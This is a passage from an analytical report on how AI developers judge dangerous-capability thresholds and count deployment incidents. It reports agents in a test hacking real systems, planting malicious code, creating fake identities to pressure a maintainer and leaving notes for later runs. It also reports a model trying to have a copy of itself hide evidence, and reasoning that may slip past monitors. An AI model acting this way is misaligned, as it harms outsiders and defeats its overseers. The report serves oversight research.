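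OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI set "canary" thresholds on three tests, covering professional hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. It considered passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so failing any one of them could rule out that rating. Passing was not sufficient partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and disrupt an attack.

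GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Its clearest gain was on the simulated networks, where it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models did equally well on the puzzles. On web applications they scored 90% and 87%, a difference of about three attempts in 102, which chance could easily explain. The evidence against High included a test that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI, in which the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI would not have designated the model High under the proof rule, but might have under the probability rule.

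OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, and the company's leadership reviewed the results of earlier models and decided that the models fell short of the High threshold. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, the group found that model's safeguards sufficient.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra went from a precautionary finding to a full designation in 25 days. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It cited expert assessments and preliminary tests from the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent for risky actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported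 that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. On August 18, OpenAI still described its evidence as preliminary.

By September 1, OpenAI believed Astra met the threshold. Astra had achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the flaws in training. So it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

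The expert-led tests provide stronger evidence because Astra had to work out for itself how to break into real software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the experts supervised only to ensure safety and validate results, and could not suggest ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some standard protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

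This evidence satisfies the probability rule but falls somewhat short of proof. The definition requires exploits for "many" well-protected critical systems, or new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. Irregular found that Astra could exploit previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, but none of the seven hardest. AISI found that Astra took over a strongly defended simulated network, which supports the designation, although that network had no security staff.

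Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor its September one names anyone who made the decision. The September designation changed little about Astra's development, because OpenAI had been tightening its safeguards since August 7. If OpenAI had waited until it believed Astra was Critical, it would have started more than three weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop users' legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

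OpenAI used a different rule for Astra's biological abilities. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the company's warning level of 80%. But it had refused to answer many of the questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct because they may conceal knowledge, which raised the score to 90%. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of four such tests, so OpenAI treated it as High for biology and chemistry as a precaution. It noted that laboratory studies with human participants might still change this conclusion. OpenAI was not sure that Astra had reached this level, though it believes Astra has reached another level in the same card.

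OpenAI's finding that Astra was not Critical for biology also depends on uncertain cut-offs. The model scored below the warning level on all four relevant tests, but OpenAI said three of those levels were difficult to set. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes "early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds. A model that reaches an alert threshold may reach the corresponding capability threshold before the company next runs the tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for the framework's first level of help with cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the level itself. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Under the framework, internal safety councils review and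 approve such responses.

OpenAI's canary thresholds are similar to Google DeepMind's alerts, but OpenAI applied the High designation when GPT-5.3-Codex passed all of the canary thresholds. Google DeepMind treats an alert as a warning and decides separately whether the model has crossed the threshold, which risks applying safeguards only after the model has reached it. An alert therefore needs a deadline by which the developer either rules out a crossing or applies the safeguards.

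### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 findings

Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for new types CB-2. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

Anthropic based its CB-2 finding mostly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in it. These weaknesses limited Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human expertise. If Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, its finding for Opus 5.5 is probably wrong too.

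An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2 but raises concerns about the evidence. The finding depended heavily on human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if those three were a random sample and all considered the model inadequate, up to 63% of such experts could disagree, based on the exact 95% bound. The reviewers estimate that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, which may have led Anthropic to underestimate the model. They also found no sign that any third party had checked the CB-2 claim.

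Anthropic had been less certain about Mythos 5 in June. Its system card, *Claude Fable 5*, described the CB-2 finding as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The card also warned that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Given that much doubt, a strict precautionary rule might have led Anthropic to treat Mythos 5 as CB-2.

The wording of the threshold also mattered. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. The revised threshold requires that a model can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers seems closer to meeting the old wording than the new.

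For less severe thresholds, Anthropic has acted on weaker evidence. According to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require ASL-3, which was a stricter set of safeguards at the time, and released the model with those safeguards. The notes in *CB Threat Models* record that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" CB-1, a judgment closer to the probability rule.

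The summary of the Opus 5.5 card presents its findings as Anthropic's judgement, without identifying who approved them. It cites external test results that agreed with Anthropic's separate finding on automated AI research.

### The EU's safety margin

The EU's Code of Practice doesn't prescribe any of the four rules, but it requires a safety margin, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for proof. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's chapter, developers must apply a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. It has to be appropriate for the risk and take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

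- The source of the risk may change, for example because the model's abilities improve after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong. Testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, or similar assessments may have a poor record.
- Safeguards may fail because someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts them.

The code gives no numbers, but a developer could derive a margin from its own records. Suppose the developer's limit is that people trying to misuse a model may complete at most 5% of a set of dangerous tasks. With safeguards off, the model completes 40% of the tasks, and the safeguards stop 95% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The estimated rate is 40% × 5% = 2%, well within the limit. The developer then adds an allowance for each uncertainty.

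| Uncertainty | What the developer's records show | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement before the next assessment | Updates have raised scores by up to a fifth | × 1.2 |
| Weak elicitation | Outside testers have achieved scores up to a quarter higher | × 1.25 |
| Failing safeguards | New jailbreaks have doubled the share of attempts that get through | × 2 |

With these allowances, the rate is 2% × 1.2 × 1.25 × 2 = 6%, which is over the limit. The developer could improve its safeguards so that they stop about 96% of attempts in tests instead of 95%. If it can't, the model can complete no more than 5% / (5% × 3), or about 33%, of the tasks with safeguards off. To allow for chance as well, and show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 33%, the developer would need the model to complete at most 25 tasks in a test of 100.

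Multiplying the worst case for each of the three uncertainties may be stricter than necessary, since the worst cases are unlikely to occur together. But the allowances could also be too small, because records of past errors include only the problems a developer has noticed.

Anthropic has adjusted for two of these uncertainties without publishing a formula. For Opus 5.5, it chose a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" while it worked to reduce its filters' false alarms. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

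The code also has a form of alert rule. If a developer can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to take appropriate measures before proceeding. The developer must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. In its Model Report, it must describe the margin and explain how it decided to proceed, so the AI Office should learn more about these decisions than OpenAI discloses in its public announcements.

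### Keeping suspected and established crossings apart

Precautionary declarations make it harder to count how many models have reached a dangerous level, as the 2026 findings show. A simple tally doesn't separate models that have crossed a threshold from those that developers treat as having crossed it.

| Model and threshold | Date | Developer's finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High for cybersecurity | February 5 | Treated as reached | Passed three canary tests |
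| GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity | August 7 | Could not rule it out | Preliminary tests and expert assessments |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity | September 1 | Reached | Exploits for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system |
| GPT-6 Astra, High for biology and chemistry | September 3 | Treated as reached | Three of four scores above the warning level |
| Claude Opus 5.5, CB-1 | September 22 | Treated as reached | Not set out in the card's summary |
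| Claude Opus 5.5, CB-2 | September 22 | Not reached | Weaknesses shared with Mythos 5.1 |

Ignoring the difference would give a count of four crossings, or five if Astra's two cybersecurity findings were counted separately. In only one case, the developer said that it believed the model had reached the threshold.

The number of crossings counted also grows when developers apply a finding to later models. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic treats that model as having passed the thresholds it treats earlier models as passing. This is a sensible precaution for a model of similar ability. But if a developer applies one uncertain finding to five versions, a tally will show five crossings even though nobody has established the first. The developer also has less reason to find out whether the threshold was crossed, because its safeguards are already in place.

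The main reply to this objection is that missing a crossing usually does more harm than declaring one needlessly. A needless declaration delays a release and blocks some legitimate work, but the developer can withdraw it. If the developer misses a crossing, a dangerous model may go without safeguards, and the resulting harm may be irreversible. In the example with 45 successes, the 16% chance of a crossing justifies a declaration if a missed crossing would do more than about five times as much harm as a needless declaration.

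gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* adds that gaps in measurement bias findings towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels to counter this. It points out that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both CB-1 and CB-2 with Mythos 5, although it had concluded that the model met only CB-1. A count of declared crossings would therefore miss a case in which the developer was worried enough to act.

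The reply justifies applying safeguards early, but a developer can do that without recording a suspected crossing as established. The developer should keep two categories, *precautionary* and *established*, and record the date, the decision rule, the evidence and who approved it for each finding. Astra's cybersecurity entry would be precautionary from August 7 and established from September 1, and would count as one crossing. When a developer carries a finding over to a new version, the entry should cite the original evidence.

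Confirmed and precautionary crossings must trigger the same safeguards, because otherwise a developer could avoid them by calling every crossing precautionary. Each precautionary entry needs a review date, perhaps six months later, when the developer must confirm it, withdraw it or explain what evidence is still missing.

Separate records would also show how good a developer's judgement is. If a developer later confirmed 15 of 20 precautionary findings, it would probably be declaring crossings too late and should lower its alert levels. If it confirmed only one, it might be able to raise them. Developers need to follow up findings of "not crossed" too, because one that has had to reverse several needs a wider safety margin.

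## How to count breaches over time once a model is in use

A model version crosses a capability threshold once, but it can exceed a behaviour limit or cause an incident any day people use it. To tell whether such events are becoming more common, a developer has to decide what counts as one event, measure how much people used the model, and estimate how many events went undetected.

### Incidents, runs and actions

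The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, about 700 agents or more than 17,000 actions. AISI faced the same choice on a smaller scale in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks, over 122 runs in total. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

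AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, all by two models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions | Actions per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 | 5.7 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 | 15.6 |

To calculate the share of actions that were unsanctioned, AISI would also need the total number of actions the agents took. If they averaged 500 actions per run, for example, 19 of 61,000 were unsanctioned, or 0.03%. Both 8.2% and 0.03% would be correct, and a developer that could choose the unit after seeing the results would be tempted to report the lower figure.

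Runs are a better unit than actions for comparing these models, because it is obvious where one run ends and the next begins, while an agent that creates three fake accounts could be counted as taking one action or three. But the runs were not fully separate. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If the runs had been independent, an exact test would put the chance of a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol at about 2%. Because agents helped one another across runs, the evidence for a difference between the models is weaker than that.

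AISI wrote that the 19 cases were "not separate incidents". Most came from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, and AISI declared one security incident. It found no resulting real-world harm, so a count of harmful outcomes would be zero.

Some databases count events that no developer would record as an incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), one of its entries, covers the launch of Astra. Nobody had reported any harm from the launch, but the entry describes the model as able to cause serious harm. Including hazards is reasonable in a database meant to give early warning. However, the number of entries may then rise because there are more launches and more press coverage, even if models behave no differently.

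A developer can avoid most of these disputes by counting incidents and recording how many runs or sessions, separate actions and affected people each one involved. Its rules should also specify which of these counts the limit applies to.

### Grouping similar incidents

The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer cover several similar serious incidents in one report. This saves work when a single fault affects many customers, but it makes the number of reports a poor guide to the number of incidents. For example, a faulty update might cause a coding agent to delete files belonging to 40 customers over three weeks. If one developer submitted a single report and another with the same fault submitted 40, the first would appear 40 times safer by report count. A grouped report should therefore state how many events it covers, how many customers they affected, and when the first and last occurred.

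Developers also need a rule for when one incident ends and the next begins. They could count events with the same cause as one incident until they fix that cause. If agents get through the same gap in a sandbox on March 1, 5 and 9, and the developer closes the gap on March 10, that is one incident with three events. If an agent gets through the gap again on April 20, the fix has failed and a new incident begins. Under this rule alone, a developer that never fixed the gap would benefit, because every later event would count as part of the first incident. To prevent this, developers could also count a new incident for every 30 days the gap stays open.

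Sorting events this way requires records from before anyone knew there was an incident. The European Commission's chapter warns that such information is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer becomes aware of the incident, and gives this as the reason for documenting it in advance.

### Exposure

Suppose a developer records 3 serious events in 10 million sessions in one quarter, and 6 in 40 million sessions in the next. The count has doubled, but the rate has fallen by half, from 0.3 to 0.15 events per million sessions. The number of sessions is the exposure, meaning the amount of use over which the developer counts events.

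With so few events, the fall in the rate could easily be chance. If the true rate was the same in both quarters, each of the nine events had a 20% chance of falling in the first quarter, which had 10 of the 50 million sessions. The binomial formula gives the chance that three or more of them fell there:

P(3 or more of 9) = 1 − 0.8^9 − 9 × 0.2 × 0.8^8 − 36 × 0.2² × 0.8^7 ≈ 0.26

A fall at least this large would therefore appear in about 25% of such comparisons even if the underlying rate had not changed. That figure comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall. A two-sided test, which also counts equally unlikely rises, gives about 40%. If the developer had recorded 30 events and then 60 over the same numbers of sessions, the one-sided figure would be about 0.2%, and the developer could be confident that the rate had fallen.

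The choice of exposure measure, such as sessions or hours, can also create or remove a trend. Suppose the average session lasted six minutes in the first quarter but only three in the second, because many new customers asked quick questions. The agents worked for 1 million hours in the first quarter and 2 million in the second. The rate was 3 breaches per million agent-hours in both quarters, but the rate per session fell by half. Hours are usually the better measure for agents that work on long tasks, since an eight-hour session gives an agent far more opportunities to do something wrong than a five-minute one.

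In OpenAI's tests of "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, longer sessions were flagged for violations more often. OpenAI gave each agent a series of tasks in the same environment and checked whether it went beyond what the user had authorised. The monitor flagged moderate violations in 8.6% of series with seven tasks and 19.7% of series with twelve. If the risk per task had stayed constant, about 14% of the twelve-task series would have had violations. The rest of the increase may be chance, or the agents may lose track of their permissions as tasks accumulate. A rate per series therefore means little unless the number of tasks is also reported.

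The count still matters when the rate falls. Deleting six people's data is worse than deleting three people's, however many other sessions went well. At a steady 0.15 events per million sessions, a service that grew to a billion sessions a quarter would cause 150 events in that quarter. A limit on the rate alone would let the total harm grow with the business, so a developer should publish both numbers and separately cap the number of its most serious events.

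Exposure also has to be counted separately for each model version. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 models in August, it kept the July versions in its coding agent, Codex, and in another product called Work. A count under the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" could therefore combine two versions. If the July version caused 4 events in 2 million sessions and the August version caused 1 event in 8 million, the combined rate would be 0.5 per million, which is a quarter of the July version's rate and four times the August version's.

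### Missed events and false alarms

A developer can count only the events it detects. In AISI's test, the unsanctioned activity began on July 25, but nobody noticed it until the morning of July 28. General security monitoring then flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff quickly found the malicious code proposal in one run, and a review of all 122 runs later raised the number with unsanctioned actions to ten. If the agent had not used Tor, AISI might not have recorded any of them.

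AISI is now building a system to monitor each test as it runs, and is checking past tests for similar behaviour. Both could raise its count without any change in the models. The same can happen when a developer improves its monitor. The table uses the earlier example of a developer that recorded 3 events in 10 million sessions and then 6 in 40 million, and divides each count by the share of events that the monitor catches.

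| Share of events detected, first and second quarter | Estimated true events | Estimated rate per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, then 60% | 5, then 10 | 0.5, then 0.25 |
| 30%, then 60% | 10, then 10 | 1.0, then 0.25 |
| 60%, then 15% | 5, then 40 | 0.5, then 1.0 |

In the middle row, the recorded count doubles only because the monitor has improved. In the last row, the true rate doubles, but the recorded rate halves because the monitor has become worse. Penalizing developers for every rise in the count would discourage them from looking harder for breaches.

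Developers can estimate what share of events their monitor detects by planting known cases in the traffic and counting how many it catches. They can also compare two methods of detection. If a monitor finds 40 events, customers report 25, and 10 appear on both lists, the monitor caught 10 of the 25 that customers reported, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all events, that suggests a total of about 100, although the two lists together contain only 55. The estimate will be too low if the monitor and the customers tend to catch the same conspicuous events. Developers also have to run a new monitor, like a new grader, on the old transcripts before they can compare the counts. This won't always be possible, because some customers' contracts forbid the developer to keep their data.

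The exposure should include only sessions that the monitor covers. OpenAI has extended its internal misalignment monitoring to customers' use of Astra in Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API, but not the Chat Completions API. For some Responses API requests, the monitor checks each request separately and can't connect them into a complete session. If 25 million of 40 million sessions had full monitoring and the monitor found 5 events, the rate would be 0.2 per million. Dividing by all 40 million would give 0.125 per million, but that treats the 15 million other sessions as if they had no events.

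False alarms inflate the count. A monitor that wrongly flagged only 1 session in 100,000 would produce 400 false alarms in 40 million sessions, far outnumbering 6 real events. In each of two tests of dots, the monitor flagged one apparent attempt to get around a restriction, and OpenAI's reviewers found that both flags were false. Without their review, the count in each test would have been one instead of zero. For serious events, a developer should count only cases that a person has confirmed, and should also publish the number of flags still awaiting review.

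### OpenAI's published rates and severity classes

OpenAI has published several estimates of how its models would behave in use, most of them from a method it calls deployment simulation. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes the final reply from each and has a new model write a replacement. An automated system then labels the new replies. This lets OpenAI use real requests to estimate how often a behaviour would occur before it releases the model.

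OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 ChatGPT conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the company's harassment policy. It also forecast that, compared with GPT-5.5, disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns and unacceptable replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI based the forecasts on conversations without images or audio, from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. The forecasts cover what the model writes, so a filter might still stop some of these replies before they reach a user. OpenAI warned that the automated labels may be less precise for rare behaviour.

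To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and compared the results with the rates it had observed. The median error was a factor of 1.2 across types of disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, such as misrepresenting completed work. A forecast change of 10% or 20% in one category is therefore within the method's usual error, although comparing two simulations cancels some of that error.

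OpenAI uses a severity scale from 0 to 4 for coding agents. Levels 1 and 2 cover minor faults, typically overstated confidence or success. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 applies only when the monitor classifies the behaviour as part of a broader misaligned plan.

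In July, OpenAI reported that Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulations of OpenAI staff's coding work. It saw an increase of similar size when it monitored how staff actually used Sol, which is better evidence than a simulation. In September, it compared Sol with Astra on 54,218 past tasks.

| Published figure | Result | Unit | Exposure | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment violations, Sol | 8.6 per 100,000 | Conversation turn | Sample of past ChatGPT conversations | Automated labels |
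| Level 3 or higher | Sol 73 (0.135%), Astra 34 (0.063%) | Final turn of an internal coding task | 54,218 simulated tasks per model | AI monitor that judges the model's reasoning |
| Levels 1 and 2 | Sol 19.46%, Astra 13.62% | Same | Same | Same |
| Level 4 | None for either model | Same | Same | Same |

The gap between 73 and 34 is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI also used the same tasks and the same monitor for both models. Otherwise, its increase in the number of categories it tracks, from 6 to 11, could have affected the comparison.

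But the monitor may be worse at detecting Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI's tests found that Astra's written reasoning is often shorter than Sol's and leaves out more of the evidence a monitor needs. If the monitor's detection rate for level 3 actions were only 47% as high for Astra as for Sol (34 / 73), the two models would have the same true rate of those actions. OpenAI hasn't shown that detection fell that far, and some of its other tests, which don't depend on the written reasoning, also favour Astra. METR found it especially plausible that models may learn to hide their faults, because OpenAI had reported cases of a model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. According to METR, outsiders can't settle the question by testing a model before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

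These rates may also understate the risk a user faces over a whole session, because each simulation covers only the final turn of a task. If every turn carried a 0.063% risk of a level 3 action, a 20-turn session would carry a risk of about 1.3%.

Severity classes are useful only if the developer keeps the counts separate. Astra received about 7,400 flags at levels 1 and 2 and 34 at level 3. Suppose its successor received 10% fewer minor flags but ten times as many serious ones. The total would fall from about 7,420 to about 6,990, and a single "misalignment rate" would show an improvement of 6%.

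The absence of level 4 flags is weak evidence that the most serious behaviour is rare. By the rule of three, zero events in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 18,000. If OpenAI's staff ran a million such tasks a year, that rate would produce about 55 level 4 events. The definition of level 4 also depends on how the monitor classifies a model's intentions. OpenAI wrote in September, after the attack on Hugging Face, that only false alarms and artificial tests had ever triggered level 4. So either the monitor had not assessed the runs involved, or it had not classified the attack as part of a broader misaligned plan. A scale for counting breaches should have a class for severe harm to outsiders, whatever the model intended.

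### How US ozone limits tolerate bad days

Regulators in other fields have long had to decide how many times a limit may be exceeded. The US limit for ozone in outdoor air is 70 parts per billion, averaged over eight hours. For each monitoring station, officials take the highest eight-hour average of every day and find the fourth-highest of these values in each year. The station meets the standard if the average of these yearly figures over three years is no higher than 70.

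If the fourth-highest values are 68, 74 and 66, the average is 69.3 and the station passes, even though at least four days in the second year were over the limit. The rule is lenient because ozone forms in sunlight and heat, so an unusually hot summer can produce several bad days even while pollution is falling. If one bad day broke the standard, areas would move in and out of compliance with the weather. Plans to cut emissions take years, and local governments need a more stable measure of whether the plans are working.

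Under this rule, the size of the three worst exceedances doesn't affect whether a station passes. A station passes if it has one day at 150 every year and no other day over 70, but fails if it has four days at 71 every year and none higher.

A developer could copy the ozone method by measuring each week how often a released model answers restricted questions, then comparing the fourth-highest weekly rate of the year with the threshold. This would prevent a brief fault in the grader from causing a breach, but it would also excuse a filter that failed completely for three weeks. Attackers who learned that the filter had failed would concentrate their attempts in those weeks, whereas nobody can use a high-ozone day to do more damage.

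### How bank regulators sort exceptions into zones

Some banks use their own models to calculate market risk. For each trading day, they estimate a loss that they expect to exceed only 1% of the time. A day when the actual loss is larger counts as an exception. Under rules from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, regulators count a bank's exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year, and use the total to place it in a green, yellow or red zone.

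A bank with an accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions a year on average. The binomial formula gives the probability that this bank lands in each zone, and the probability for a bank whose losses exceed its estimates three times as often as they should. Both calculations assume that exceptions on different days are independent.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Accurate model (1%) | Poor model (3%) |
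|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89% | 13% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 11% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 22% |

The yellow zone exists because a bank could have five to nine exceptions with either an accurate model or a faulty one. The regulator looks for an explanation and usually requires the bank to hold more capital as the number rises. In the red zone, bad luck is such an unlikely explanation that the regulator presumes the model is faulty. Banks have a reason to make honest daily estimates, because a low estimate reduces the capital they need at first but leads to more exceptions later.

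This rule suits AI developers better than the ozone rule because it tests a forecast. OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for Sol. After release, it could draw a fresh random sample of 100,000 turns and label them in the same way. A count of 0 to 12 violations would be green, 13 to 20 yellow, and 21 or more red. These zones would give nearly the same risk of a false alarm as the bank rule. If the forecast was right, about 10% of samples would be yellow or red, and only about 1 in 4,000 would be red. OpenAI might want slightly wider zones to allow for error in the simulation.

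Such a check works only if the developer keeps its method stable until it has the results. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI wrote that it could not fairly validate its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. It promised to prioritize such checks for future cards.

### Rare catastrophic events

Both rules depend on frequent measurements and on exceedances that society can absorb. A day of high ozone harms people with asthma, and a trading loss reduces a bank's capital, but the city survives, and the bank usually does too. Neither rule gives extra weight to an enormous exceedance. Under the bank rule, a loss one dollar over the estimate and a loss that ruins the bank each count as one exception. The rule's green zone, which allows up to four exceptions a year, would make no sense if each exception were a catastrophe.

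The statistics also fail when events are very rare. Suppose a developer's models would cause a catastrophe once every ten years on average. The chance of three years without one would be 74%, and it would still be 55% if the risk doubled. The developer would need about 30 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one every ten years.

AI models change too quickly for a three-year average like the one used for ozone, where a monitoring station can stay in the same place for decades. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI released two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol. A three-year average would combine the records of many models, and a long clean record from weaker models could hide the danger of the newest one. Developers should count events separately for each version and restart the count when a version gains new abilities or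 tools. They should also keep a company-wide total, so that a developer can't erase its record by releasing a new version after each bad month.

A single confirmed event in the most severe class should be enough to trigger the strictest response. Whether a developer can have that event excused is a separate question, and the answer should not depend on how many clean sessions came before it.

Waiting for a severe event is unacceptable, so the developer has to count the steps that could lead to one. Suppose agents try to leave their sandbox 200 times a year, 1 attempt in 50 succeeds, and 1 success in 20 would cause severe harm. The developer would then expect 200 / 50 / 20 = 0.2 severe events a year, or one every five years. If attempts rise to 400 the next year, the estimate doubles, even if no one has been harmed yet. A more capable model may make more attempts and also succeed more often,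 so the developer needs to estimate all three numbers again for each release.

AISI's test is a good reason to count attempts. A count of harms would have been zero, yet AISI judged that several attempts came close to succeeding and that the outcome depended on human vigilance. The maintainer prevented harm by rejecting the malicious code, but the agent's attempt would have been the same if a less careful person had approved it.

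## Which exceedances may be excused as exceptional

Some breaches should be excused because nobody could have prevented their cause, such as an earthquake. But a developer that judges its own excuses could reduce its count of breaches to zero without making its models any safer. US air-quality law has a procedure for deciding which excuses to accept, and its tests suit the ones that AI companies offered in the summer of 2026.

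### The US rule on exceptional events

Smoke from a distant wildfire can push ozone over the limit in a city that had nothing to do with the fire. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets states ask it to ignore such readings when it decides whether an area meets the standard. EPA's *Proposed Revisions to the Exceptional Events Rule* (2016) defines an exceptional event by three main tests:

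- There is a clear causal relationship between the event and the exceedance.
- The event is not reasonably controllable or preventable.
- It is a natural event, or a human activity that is unlikely to recur at the same location.

Before an exceedance can be excused, the state has to supply proof that the EPA accepts. An older text of the rule in *Code of Federal Regulations (alpha)* requires a demonstration "to EPA's satisfaction". According to the EPA, typical events include wildfires, dust storms, volcanic activity and prescribed fires, which land managers set to burn off fuel before a larger fire can start.

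EPA's (2017) comparison of the 2007 and 2016 versions of the rule describes the evidence. A state compares the reading with others from the same monitor at other times, and it must show that the event could not reasonably have been controlled or prevented. Under the 2007 version, the state also had to show that the exceedance would not have happened "but for" the event. Natural events don't have to be rare, so a state that has fires every summer can apply each time.

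Excluding a few days can decide whether an area complies. Suppose a station's fourth-highest ozone values are 70 and 69 parts per billion in the first two years, and its six highest days in the third year are 91, 84, 79, 76, 72 and 70. The third year's fourth-highest value is 76, so the three-year average is 71.7, which exceeds the limit of 70. If the EPA accepts that smoke caused the two highest readings and excludes them, the third year's value falls to 70 and the average to 69.7, so the station passes. Missouri requested such an exclusion for the St. Louis area in November 2025. The EPA granted part of the request in January 2026 and relied on that exclusion when it proposed to find that the Missouri side of the area had met the ozone standard.

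People disagree about how strict the test for excusing an exceedance should be. EPA (2025) argues that counting pollution a state could not prevent "can be unfair" and that the paperwork is too burdensome. In 2026 an EPA official, quoted in Oklahoma Farm Report's *EPA Releases Tools to Assist Air Agencies in Exceptional Events Demonstrations*, described states' frustration at "being penalized for emissions that are out of their control". A Senate bill, the *Wildfire Emissions Prevention Act of 2026*, would require the EPA to make exceptional events easier and cheaper to demonstrate.

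The environmental groups NRDC and Sierra Club (2016) warned that excusing exceedances too readily has "a corrosive effect" on air-quality standards. A state has less reason to clear brush if it can always exclude smoke-affected readings. Jacobson (2025), in *Exceptional Events Rule*, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggested that applying the rule more strictly could encourage states to prevent fires.

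### Break-ins during tests by Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic looked for similar incidents in 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that supplied the test environment, had left them with access.

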